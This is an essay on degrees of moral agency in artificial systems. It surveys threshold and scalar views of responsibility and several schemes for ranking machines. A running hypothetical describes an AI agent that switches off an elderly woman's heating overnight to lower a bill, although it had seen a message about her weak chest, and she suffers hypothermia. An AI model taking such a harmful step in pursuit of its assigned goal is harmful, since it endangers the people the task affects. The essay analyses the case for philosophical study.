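# Degrees of Moral Agency in Artificial Systems

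## What moral agency is and what could come in degrees

Moral agency is the capacity to do right and wrong, and on most accounts others can hold a being that has it responsible for its acts. Ordinary adults are the usual example. Philosophers have long argued over whether young children, people with serious cognitive impairments, animals and companies are moral agents. Since about 2000, they and computer scientists have also argued over computers and robots, under the name "artificial moral agents". Most of these arguments are about whether something is a moral agent at all. But a being can have more or less of the abilities that people usually cite, such as understanding reasons, foreseeing harm and self-control. So perhaps a machine could be a moral agent in part, which would raise the question of what partial agency means for blame.

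An old woman's heating goes off on a January night, and by morning she is in hospital with hypothermia. This could have happened in five ways. A faulty thermostat may have cut the boiler, or the dog may have pawed the control panel. Her seven-year-old grandson, sent to bed early, may have switched the heating off to get back at her, knowing that she suffers in the cold. Her adult lodger may have done it for much the same reason, after a quarrel about the rent. Or an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal) may have switched the boiler off at two in the morning, after her daughter told it to bring down the energy bill and left it running overnight. In that case, the agent had access to the family's messages, including one about the old woman's weak chest.

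We can ask of each version whether the cause of the harm did wrong and whether anyone can fairly blame it. For the thermostat, the answer to both questions is clearly no. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that when people say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean only that it is not performing its function. Most people would say that the dog did nothing wrong either, though they might shut it in the kitchen next time to prevent a repeat. The grandson did do something wrong, and the adults will tell him so, but few of them would blame him the way they would blame the lodger, who also did wrong and has no excuse. There is no agreed answer to either question for the AI agent.

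The grandson is a useful case because the two questions get different answers for him. Semler bases her account of moral agency on that difference. She uses the term "deontic moral agent" for a being whose acts can be wrong, even if nobody can hold it responsible for them. Even an ordinary adult can do wrong without being blameworthy, for example by stealing a colleague's dog under threat. If a single act can be wrong but not blameworthy, she reasons, there could be beings whose wrong acts are never blameworthy. On her account, such a being must be able to act intentionally and have some grasp of moral concepts. A lion has no notion of wrongness, so it does no wrong when it kills. A toddler who shares his toys only to get more playtime does not qualify either, but a seven-year-old who knows that it is wrong to hurt his grandmother seems to.

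### Agents, patients and responsibility

Programmers use "agent" for software that pursues a goal over several steps, while philosophers use it for a being that acts rather than merely behaves. Calling a system an "AI agent" is therefore little evidence that it is an agent in the philosophical sense. Semler explains that, on the most widely accepted theory, an event is an action if mental states such as beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Ice on a pavement can injure a pedestrian without being an agent. Some philosophers accept less demanding notions of action, on which even bacteria act, but Semler thinks these are too weak to support moral agency.

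"Autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) contrasts two senses. Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it can do complex tasks for long periods with no human in the loop. Moral philosophers call a person autonomous if she acts on her own authentic thoughts and motives and can control what she does. The overnight agent plainly has autonomy in the first sense, and whether it has any in the second is part of the dispute.

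Writers also mean different things by "moral agent". Semler counts eight meanings, including a being that has moral obligations, is open to praise and blame, acts competently in moral matters, or is answerable to others. A being can fit at least some of these meanings without fitting others. An AI agent might act competently across a wide range of moral situations and still have no moral obligations, so the claim that a machine is "partly a moral agent" is incomplete unless it specifies which meaning is intended.

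A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong. The old woman is both an agent and a patient, while most people think the dog is only a patient. The common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out a moral agent that nobody can wrong. An AI agent without feelings might be a moral agent of this kind. Whether the AI agent wronged the old woman is therefore a separate question from whether her daughter would wrong the AI agent by deleting it.

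"Responsible" has at least three everyday uses, and the example contains all of them. The faulty thermostat was responsible for the cold because it caused it. The daughter was responsible for her mother's care because she had a duty to provide it. The lodger is morally responsible for what he did, meaning that his relation to his act makes it proper for others to hold him to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes this last sense from the other two. According to the encyclopedia's entry on computing, most analyses share at least three conditions for moral responsibility. The person's action must have a causal connection to the outcome, and the person must be able to know and consider the likely consequences and be free to choose. If somebody had labelled the boiler switch "hall light", the lodger would not have met the second condition,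 because he would have had no way of knowing that he would cause harm.

### The standard and functionalist views

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find two rival views in the debate about machines on what internal properties, if any, a moral agent needs. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, one of this view's main defenders, argues that an entity acts only when an internal state, made up of its own beliefs, desires and the like, amounts to a reason and directly causes what its body does. She argues that computers have no such states, so they behave but never act.

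On the functionalist view, behaving and responding in the right way is enough for moral agency. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, the view's clearest defenders, speak of a "mind-less morality" and look for a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change itself independently and adapts. They argue partly from the fact that nobody observes another person's mental states directly. People ascribe minds and moral agency to one another based on observable behaviour, and the functionalist concludes that moral agency consists in that behaviour. This conclusion is open to doubt, since the behaviour could be evidence of moral agency without being what moral agency consists in. Johansson, as Behdadi and Munthe describe the position, avoids this conclusion by accepting that moral agency may require subjective mental states, but would treat whoever shows the usual signs of them as if it had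 them.

Semler takes a position between these two views, holding that moral agency requires mental states but not consciousness. She concluded in January 2025 that existing AI systems lacked the kind of mental states required.

Neither view settles whether moral agency comes in degrees. A defender of the standard view could say that consciousness is all or nothing but that rationality and self-control vary. A functionalist could say that systems differ in how much they adapt but that only those past a certain point are moral agents.

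### Three kinds of responsibility

When people hold the lodger responsible, they may be doing more than one thing. In a 1996 article summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it comes from his values and so shows where he stands on what matters. Holding him accountable involves demanding certain conduct of him and responding adversely when he falls short. In Levy's version, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, someone is accountable for an act if others can fairly sanction him for it. Accountability thus depends on fairness in a way that attributability does not. A man whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for others may act out of a cruelty that is truly his own, and it may still be unfair to blame him in full.

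Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a complete theory needs a further kind of responsibility, answerability, which concerns whether someone can answer for their judgement about what to do. Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, ties each kind to a capacity. Attributability requires a character, meaning a person's cares and commitments. Answerability requires access to the reasons against what one did, because to ask someone "Why did you do that?" is to ask why they did it rather than not. Accountability requires the ability to regard other people, meaning to take them seriously, which depends on empathy. Each kind also has its own fitting feelings, with disdain for bad character, regret and disapproval for poor judgement, and anger for a lack of regard.

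Shoemaker thinks these capacities are independent, so a person can have one kind of responsibility and lack another. He argues that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are fitting targets of anger although they cannot answer for their judgements, while psychopaths can answer for their judgements but are not fitting targets of anger. Earlier theories tended to place such people wholly inside or wholly outside the community of responsible agents. On Shoemaker's theory they are responsible in some ways and not in others, which makes them partly responsible without requiring that responsibility come in degrees.

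Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it, so nobody is morally responsible for her height. On this view, attributability without answerability is not a form of responsibility, and accountability is answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to others. Smith and Shoemaker disagree partly about examples, such as a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer whom she judges worthless. Shoemaker thinks that her care reflects on who she is, although she could not justify it by reasons. Smith thinks that it does rest on reasons, which come from the mother's history with her son, but admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement rationally.

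The disagreement matters for the AI agent because the agent's abilities are likely to be uneven. If asked why it switched off the boiler, it will give reasons, perhaps good ones, though a fluent answer does not prove that it acted on those reasons. It is much more doubtful that it can take the old woman seriously in the way that regard requires, and it is hard to say what would count as a sanction against it. On Shoemaker's view, the agent could be answerable to some extent without being accountable at all. Smith's view rules this out. If it makes sense to demand a justification from the agent, then the agent is open to moral criticism whenever it breaks an obligation, and if it makes no sense, the agent is not responsible in any way.

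### What "degrees" can mean

People who say that moral agency comes in degrees may mean that a being can have more or less of the capacities it requires. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing notes that people ascribe more autonomy to an adult than to a child, and less to someone under the influence of an addiction. Responsiveness to reasons also varies. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on responsibility calls the most influential of its type, distinguish weak, moderate and strong responsiveness and hold that responsibility requires the moderate sort. A moderately responsive person may miss some sufficient reasons, but what they recognise as reasons must form an understandable pattern that includes moral reasons. On this account, the capacity varies by degree, and responsibility begins at some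 level of it.

Or they may be talking about how responsible a being is for one particular act. That depends on the circumstances as well as the being, including what it knew, what pressure it was under, and how much its act contributed to the result. The two measures can rank the same pair in opposite orders. The lodger has far more moral capacity than the grandson, but in the version with the mislabelled switch, the lodger is hardly responsible for the hypothermia, and perhaps not at all. The grandson, who knew what the switch did and wanted his grandmother to be cold, is responsible to some degree.

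Semler accepts that responsibility varies in this way, but she denies that a being can be partly subject to judgments of wrongdoing. An act may be wrong in some respects and right in others, but she thinks it makes no sense to say that the grandson is to some degree the sort of being whose acts can be wrong.

"Degrees" can also refer to how much blame one party deserves compared with others. Blaming one party more does not require blaming the others less, because a harm does not come with a fixed stock of blame. Suppose that the lodger switched off the boiler while a second lodger, acting on his own, shut off the gas, and that either act would have been enough to stop the heating. Neither man's responsibility is halved because the other also acted. If it took both acts to stop the heating, there is a better argument that each man is responsible for less, but only because each contributed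 less, and the argument would apply equally if a frozen valve had shut off the gas instead of the second lodger. Compensation does have a fixed total, since payments have to add up to the loss and one party can pay less if another pays more, and it is easy to make the mistake of treating blame the same way.

Computer accidents show why this comparison is hard to make. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame a single person. That difficulty doesn't show that nobody was to blame, or that everybody was only slightly to blame.

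So "the AI agent was partly to blame" could mean that the agent has some of the capacities of a moral agent, that it is somewhat responsible for switching off the boiler, or that it deserves less blame than the daughter. These claims are separate. If a fault had hidden the message about the weak chest, the agent would have the same capacities but would be less responsible for switching off the boiler, if it could be responsible at all. And the daughter may be fully to blame for leaving the agent unsupervised, whatever its capacities or responsibility.

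The difference matters in practice now that people leave AI agents to work unsupervised for hours. When someone causes harm with an ordinary tool, a person usually chose the harmful step. In this case, the daughter asked for a lower bill, the developers built a system for general use, and no person decided to turn off the heating. Some philosophers fear that such cases produce responsibility gaps, which are harms for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Partial moral agency in the machine could fill such a gap only if the machine were responsible for the act, and evidence that it has a good deal of moral capacity would not be enough to show that.

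## Arguments over whether moral agency has a threshold

Moral agency may not come in degrees, even if the capacities behind it do. Whether it does depends on how it relates to those capacities, and there are four main possibilities.

Moral agency might have a single threshold of capacity, with everything that reaches it a moral agent to the same degree. It might instead have a threshold with degrees above it, so that a thermostat and a dog are not moral agents at all, while some moral agents are so to a greater degree than others. Or it might come in degrees with no threshold, so that even a dog has a little. There might also be several thresholds, each for a different practice. A child may understand enough for his parents to tell him off, but not enough for a court to punish him or for a landlord to hold him to a lease. In that case, whether the child is a moral agent depends on the practice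 in question.

### Equal standing from unequal capacities

Philosophers developed much of the case for thresholds in a related debate about why all humans have equal rights although their abilities differ. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based equality on moral personality, meaning the capacities for a conception of the good and a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls argued that being a moral person is a "range property", like being inside a circle. A point near the edge is as much inside the circle as the point at the centre. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, reports wide agreement that this is one of the most promising ways to explain how people with unequal capacities can be moral equals.

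The circle shows that an equal status can rest on unequal capacities, but not that any particular status does. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, objects that Rawls gave no good reason to ignore differences above the line. He compares such views to a theory that bases moral status on height, with taller being better, and makes everyone over six feet a first-class citizen. If height matters, why don't people well over six feet rank above people who just reach it?

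Arneson also complained that the position of the line looks arbitrary, an objection that *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) treats as a pressing problem for theories of moral status generally. Replacing the line with a wide band answers part of the objection. Suppose that beings below one level of ability are clearly not persons, beings above a much higher level clearly are, and those in between are "near-persons" whose status is unsettled. Then no tiny difference in ability makes a huge difference in status. But the most perceptive saint may still be far above someone who only just counts as a person. Arneson asks what would be wrong with saying that this gap matters as much as the gap between that person and a near-person.

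One way to avoid the question is to find a capacity that has no degrees. Arneson considers the capacity to set goals for oneself, which a Kantian might say a being either has or lacks. He imagines a creature that sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. It has the capacity but is hardly a person. Personhood seems to depend on setting sensible goals in response to complicated considerations, an ability that comes in degrees. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, also thinks that equal status needs a property without degrees, and tentatively proposes the capacity for consciousness. Even if that capacity can justify equal moral status, it can't distinguish moral agents from other beings, since a mouse is probably conscious but does no wrong.

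In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) defends range properties more directly. He accepts that the underlying differences exist, but argues that we can have moral reasons to attend only to whether someone is within the range. His reason is "opacity respect", which means treating people as opaque by declining to grade their basic abilities. A companion article, *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), distinguishes a version on which only the state owes its citizens this restraint from one on which individuals also owe it to one another.

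This answers Arneson, because it explains why someone might ignore differences they know about. But it concerns equal rights and doesn't carry over well to blame. Blaming the lodger fairly involves looking into his state of mind, including whether he was drunk, what he understood about hypothermia and how badly the quarrel had upset him. It is also hard to see why anyone would owe opacity respect to an AI agent unless the agent can be wronged.

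Arneson also considered a more practical defence. People are bad at measuring one another's rational abilities, and prejudice distorts their attempts, so treating everyone as equal may be the best policy even if it has no deeper basis. He doubted that most people meant only this by equality. He seems to have reconsidered his 1999 doubts later, since Floris lists a 2015 work of his among the prominent defences of range properties.

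### Being good enough for a task

A better argument for thresholds in moral agency starts from what a task requires. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that competence can have a threshold even though intelligence comes in degrees. To rent a room, for example, a tenant needs to understand that she must pay every month and that she may lose the room if she doesn't. A professor of property law understands much more, but this gives her no greater right to rent a room, because renting one doesn't require the extra knowledge. This is a reason to ignore differences above the threshold, and Arneson found no such reason in the theory about height.

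The threshold depends on the task, however. Someone who can rent a room may be unable to manage a large inheritance, so this argument supports several thresholds rather than one. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship laws can give people more freedom without removing protection they need. Some bioethicists would also require more competence for riskier decisions. *Competence and Paternalism* (2002) argues against this "sliding scale". A sliding scale would change the threshold according to risk, but a person would still either pass or fail for each decision.

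There is probably no level of moral agency that is good enough for morality as a whole. As Arneson says, there seems to be no upper limit to how complicated a moral problem can be, so there is no obvious point at which more understanding stops helping. A sufficient level is much more plausible for a single moral demand. To see why it should leave the heating on, the overnight agent had to grasp that cold is dangerous for an old woman with a weak chest. Being able to write a good essay on the ethics of care as well would not have helped it see this.

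Several thresholds need not fall in a single order. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (Scheessele, 2018) ranks three thresholds for moral status, meaning how much a being matters for its own sake. From lowest to highest, they are having a good of one's own (as a tree does), being able to feel pleasure and pain, and being a moral agent. Scheessele assumes that whatever passes a higher threshold also passes the lower ones, so his ranking would have no place for an AI agent that was a moral agent but had no feelings. The thresholds for different kinds of responsibility are even less likely to form a single order if Shoemaker is right that the capacities behind them are independent.

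### Degrees of responsibility

A threshold alone doesn't seem to explain everyday blame. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has depression and had trouble getting off the sofa. Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both seem responsible for breaking their promise, but Thomas seems to deserve more blame.

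Their explanation starts from the second part of Fischer and Ravizza's threshold. Besides recognising reasons in an understandable pattern, a person must have a way of making decisions that would lead her, in at least one possible situation, to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Both friends pass. Even in her depressed state, Marcia would have left her flat if it had been on fire, or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour. Coates and Swenson then ask how different things would have had to be before each friend acted on a good reason to go. For Thomas, a duller evening's television might have been enough, but Marcia would have needed something like the fire. The more different the nearest such situation is from what actually happened, the harder it was for the person to do the right thing, and the less responsible she is.

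The ability to recognise reasons also varies. Suppose a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old each rob a shop, and either would have walked away after noticing a security camera. They react equally readily to that reason, but Coates and Swenson think the 14-year-old is less responsible because she is sensitive to fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently.

This awkwardly implies that bigots may be less to blame, since they may fail to see moral reasons that are obvious to other people. Coates and Swenson reply that a man who dulled his own moral sense by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts is responsible for the result, so he is little or no less blameworthy. A man who absorbed his racism from the society around him may be somewhat less responsible, though still blameworthy. An AI agent's blind spots come mostly from its training, not from its own earlier choices, so on this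 account they would tend to reduce whatever responsibility it had.

We can ask the same question about the overnight agent. It came close to responding to the reason if a more prominent message about the weak chest would have led it to leave the heating on, and it was far from doing so if only a direct order would have worked. A trivial change of wording might also have changed what it did, but that shouldn't count as closeness, since the agent would not have been reacting to a reason.

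Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, agrees that difficulty affects blame, and counts the sacrifice that doing the right thing requires as part of difficulty. But she argues that no measure of responsiveness to reasons, however fine-grained, can fully capture difficulty. Two witnesses might be equally responsive to the reasons for telling the truth, but only one would lose her job by doing so. If both lie, she seems less to blame. Hartford (2022) thinks that difficulty lessens blame only to the extent that it makes it harder to conclude that the person cared too little. If Thomas found it hard to leave the sofa because he didn't care about his friend, the difficulty would be no excuse. It is unclear what would count as a sacrifice for an AI agent.

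These arguments make a good case for degrees of blame, but not for degrees of moral agency, since Marcia and Thomas are both ordinary adults. They also don't settle whether responsibility has degrees. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a matter of passing a threshold and allow only blameworthiness to vary, while Coates and Swenson say that both vary, but the two sides could still agree on how much blame Marcia deserves. The cases do count against a view on which nothing above the threshold varies. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues, for instance, that Kant can't explain why one person is less responsible than another, because he sees every action as either entirely free or entirely determined. A threshold with degrees above it avoids this problem. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, proposes something similar for freedom. Some actions are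 free and others are not, but an action is also more or less free depending on how sensitive the person was to reasons for and against it.

If moral agency came in degrees all the way down, no one would have to decide where it starts. But a dog that responds a little to scolding might then deserve a little blame, and most people would say that it deserves none. Scheessele mentions a similar problem for scalar views of moral status, which could imply that harming an intelligent person is worse than harming a less intelligent one.

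### Gradual capacities and vague boundaries

Moral agency need not come in degrees just because the capacities behind it do. A plank either holds or breaks, even though the load on it can increase gram by gram. To infer a gradual status from gradual capacities, we need a further premise, that more capacity always means more of the status. Something like this is plausible for blame above the threshold, as Marcia's case suggests, but not for competence to rent a room.

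A practice may need a yes-or-no answer about moral agency even if there is no sharp threshold, so that need doesn't show that a threshold exists. Legal age limits, for example, divide a gradual process of growing up, largely because courts and shopkeepers need a rule they can apply.

A status can have borderline cases without coming in degrees. There may be no exact moment at which a patient died, but no clearly dead person is more dead than another. Weight comes in degrees without being vague, since one suitcase can be exactly two kilograms heavier than another. Borderline cases are therefore poor evidence that a status is scalar. A better test is to take two beings that clearly have the status and ask whether one has more of it.

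Semler holds that being open to judgements of wrongness is all or nothing. She can still accept that there may be no fact about whether a particular four-year-old qualifies. She would have to give up her view only if some beings clearly qualified but to a lesser degree than others. Thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI agent is a moral agent is also different from thinking that it is partly one.

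### Three rules for the same scores

The choice of structure can matter more than the capacities themselves. In an invented example, a test scores three AI agents from 0 to 1 on how well they recognise and act on moral reasons, and the threshold is 0.5. A step rule gives an agent 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. A linear rule uses the score itself. A threshold-then-linear rule gives 0 up to the threshold and (score − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) above it, which is the fraction of the distance from the threshold to a perfect score that the agent has covered.

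| Rule | Agent A (score 0.3) | Agent B (score 0.6) | Agent C (score 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Threshold-then-linear | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

B and C are equal under the step rule. Under the linear rule C gets one and a half times as much as B, and under the threshold-then-linear rule it gets four times as much. Testing the agents more carefully wouldn't show which rule is right, because all three rules start from the same scores.

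Which rule is justified depends on how people want to use the result. If we want to know whether to ask an agent for its reasons, and every agent above 0.5 can give them well enough, the step rule fits because capacity beyond 0.5 makes no difference to the task. If we want to know how much blame an agent deserves, Marcia's case supports a threshold with degrees above it, but it doesn't show that blame must start from zero at the threshold. Someone who only just passes may deserve a good deal of blame, and a rule that gave 0, 0.6 and 0.9 would still have a threshold with degrees above it. The linear rule suits questions that don't depend on whether the agent is a moral agent, such as how much supervision it needs.

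The rules also differ in what they require of the test. The step rule needs only a test that can sort agents into those above the line and those below it. The other rules need equal differences in score to represent equal differences in capacity, which is hard to achieve in a test of moral competence. However, small errors near the line have a larger effect under the step rule. If an agent's true score is 0.45 and it is measured as 0.55, the step rule changes its result from 0 to 1, while each of the other rules in the table changes it by only 0.1. All of the rules assume that one number can describe the agent. An agent that gives excellent reasons but has no regard for anyone might average 0.5, which would be of very little use in deciding how to treat it.

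## Scales for ranking machines, from operational to functional morality

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen rank machines on two axes. One is autonomy, or how much the machine can do without a person directing it. The other is ethical sensitivity, or how well it can detect and use the morally relevant features of its situation. A hammer has neither, but a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. An autopilot flies a plane for hours but has hardly any ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, deals only with ethical considerations and does nothing on its own.

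Wallach and Allen use the term operational morality for machines that are low on both axes. In *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, written with Iva Smit, they explain that the designer of a simple system with a narrow job may be able to work out every option it will face and program a response to each. An article in Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient will refuse her medicine and decide beforehand what the robot should do. The people who designed the robot and those who use it are then responsible for anything right or wrong in its conduct.

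Functional morality means that machines have some ability of their own to assess moral challenges and respond to them. They need it as they work in more settings and take more considerations into account, because their designers can no longer decide every course of action in advance. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* quotes their description of agents that "monitor and regulate their behavior" in light of the harms they may cause or the duties they may neglect. Full moral agency is high on both axes. Ordinary adults have it, but Wallach thought machines were far from reaching it.

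Wallach and Allen designed the scheme for engineers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) say the task is to get machines to act as if they were moral agents, and put off the question of whether a machine could really be one. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. They suggest that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but this does little to protect the people it harms. A machine could therefore have functional morality without being blameworthy for anything.

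They also describe a case of autonomy without sensitivity. Allen drove from Texas to California and first tried to use one of his credit cards near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged his account because the purchase was so far from home, and blocked him from buying fuel. A person at the company removed the flag after Allen explained. Little was at stake, but they ask how we would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

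### Four things on the two axes

A hammer is easy to place on a scale of moral agency, and a thermostat is nearly as easy. Yale Scientific describes a thermostat as sensitive to temperature and autonomous enough to turn on a furnace or a fan. But sensitivity to temperature isn't ethical sensitivity, even where temperature matters morally, because a thermostat in an old woman's house would behave the same way in an empty warehouse.

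An autopilot has far more autonomy than a thermostat, at least within its one task. Its ethical sensitivity is close to zero, because it keeps the plane level without taking into account that the passengers could be hurt.

The overnight agent is much harder to place. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper updated July 2026) describes current AI agents, most of them built on language models, as able to form and compare plans and to set sub-goals. People still specify most of the end goals, and the agents are free only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. The overnight agent fits this description because the daughter set the goal of a lower bill and the agent chose the boiler as the way to reach it.

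Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a Theory of Functional Responsibility for AI as Sociotechnical Systems*, call the autonomy of AI systems "dubious at best" and infer that what the systems do is at least partly attributable to people. That is fair if autonomy means choosing one's own ends, but Wallach and Allen's axis is closer to measuring how much a machine does without direction. An agent that works through the night has a good deal of autonomy on that measure.

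A language-model agent differs from an autopilot most in its ethical sensitivity. Without being given a rule about weak chests, it can read the family's message and, if asked, explain why a cold house would be dangerous for the old woman. Yet it switched off the boiler, perhaps because it never connected the message with the boiler, or because it did but gave the danger too little weight. Either way, its sensitivity was low when it mattered, even if it would do very well on written questions about caring for old people. Tests of models' moral competence are needed to find out how often they fail like this.

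When Google was still piloting self-driving cars in Nevada, Wallach told Yale Scientific that even the most advanced machines had only operational morality, because their designers could generally anticipate every scenario. That claim is now out of date, since no developer could have listed all the messages, appliances and requests that the overnight agent would meet. But a system can become too complicated for its designers to predict without getting better at noticing harm. Wallach and Allen count both the autopilot and MedEthEx as functional, although the autopilot assesses no moral challenges, so readers can't tell from the term "functional morality" alone which ability a machine has.

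### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races are another example, because they reduce the need for slave boys to ride the camels. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for instance, checks that the money is in the account and often limits daily withdrawals.

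An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this in a very wide range of situations, can often justify its judgements, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult. Agents can also be unethical in some of these ways. For example, a home computer that a virus has set up to send spam is an implicit unethical agent, because the vice is built into it.

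Moor's four kinds of agent look like a ranking, but each is defined by something different: impact agents by their consequences, implicit agents by their design, explicit agents by their reasoning, and full agents by what sort of being they are. Having more of one property doesn't move a machine to the next kind. A watch that made ten million people punctual would have a huge ethical impact but be no closer to having ethics built into it. Moor accepts that one agent can belong to several kinds at once, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) examine that boundary in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* because they think it more pressing to ask what kind of ethical decisions machines can make than whether machines can be moral agents.

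Moor does treat competence as a matter of degree. A robot might decide well in some situations and badly in others, and he proposes testing this by comparing its decisions with human judgements or, better, by asking it to justify them. He suggests that after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, a robot that could keep track of supplies might distribute help more competently and fairly than people did. But competence alone doesn't entitle a robot to make decisions for people. Even if it knew what a woman ought to have for her next meal, she could still reasonably want to decide for herself. The justification test is less convincing now than it was in 2007, because language models easily produce persuasive justifications.

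The table puts the four examples on both schemes. The entries are rough, and the last row is the most open to dispute.

| | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Moor's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | Impact agent, if it is an agent at all |
| Thermostat | Very low | None | Impact agent, or implicit if it has a built-in minimum temperature |
| Autopilot | High within one task | Close to none | Implicit agent |
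| Overnight agent | High in choosing steps, low in choosing goals | Can use moral information, but unreliably | Somewhere between implicit and explicit |

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classify autopilots as implicit agents because their design has to get passengers to their destination safely and on time. They also object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so it is unclear whether an autopilot is an agent at all. They surveyed 48 machines that researchers had designed to behave ethically, but decided not to grade them by agency or autonomy because those researchers rarely discussed the subject and including it would have made the classification confusing.

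### Agency profiles

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives each system an agency profile consisting of its levels on five dimensions. He sets moral agency aside because he regards it as a special form of agency that involves acting on moral reasons. His profiles therefore show a system's degree of agency, which is only part of moral agency.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system has a little of it if treating it as having goals helps people to predict or understand what it does. This is true of a chess program but not of a pocket calculator, which doesn't seek out or maintain any particular state. A system has more of it if it represents possible outcomes and their value, and chooses the action with the highest expected value, instead of repeating whatever has worked before. Dung thinks that a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent, and that the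 other four dimensions can vary independently of one another:

- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely on learning more than on what a designer put in. ChatGPT did nothing until someone typed a message, whereas a cat starts by itself and picks up new preferences during its life.
- Efficacy is the ability to change the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, and a program that plays a character in a video game has little, because its world is virtual. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, also lack efficacy, although they score highly on everything else.
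- Planning is the ability to look ahead and make decisions that depend on one another. It requires a learned sense that an outcome can be worth having for what it makes possible later.
- Intentionality, which Dung uses in a narrower sense than Moor, is the ability to act for reasons. Having beliefs is not enough for this. The system must also be able to make those reasons its own, for example by reflecting on them and endorsing or rejecting them.

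The overnight agent scores much higher on efficacy than a chatbot because it can switch off a boiler. It also has some ability to plan. Its autonomy is hard to judge, since the daughter had to start it but nobody prompted it again for hours. Its intentionality is the most doubtful, and intentionality matters most to moral agency. Connecting a chatbot to a boiler raises its efficacy and so makes it more of an agent, but it does not make it more of a moral agent, because its intentionality is unchanged.

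Chai and Railton use a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of these independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva has a few, since it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up also has a few. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, so long as people remember how limited they are. They say that only more sophisticated agents have further capacities, such as regulating themselves in light of norms.

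Both profiles include autonomy but define it differently. Dung counts learning as something that raises a system's autonomy, while Chai and Railton score learning separately and use autonomy to mean only independence from outside control. An autonomy score from one scheme could therefore be badly misleading if used in the other.

### An index for regulators

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, thinks Moor's four kinds still help to tell passive devices from machines that make decisions, but work less well for systems that learn and generate their own outputs. He proposes a Responsibility Index that classifies systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability. He connects each factor with duties under the European Union's AI Act, linking complexity to managing systemic risk, autonomy to meaningful human oversight, and predictability to being able to interpret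 and trace what a system does. Systems with a lot of autonomy and little predictability, such as some autonomous weapons, would get the strictest oversight.

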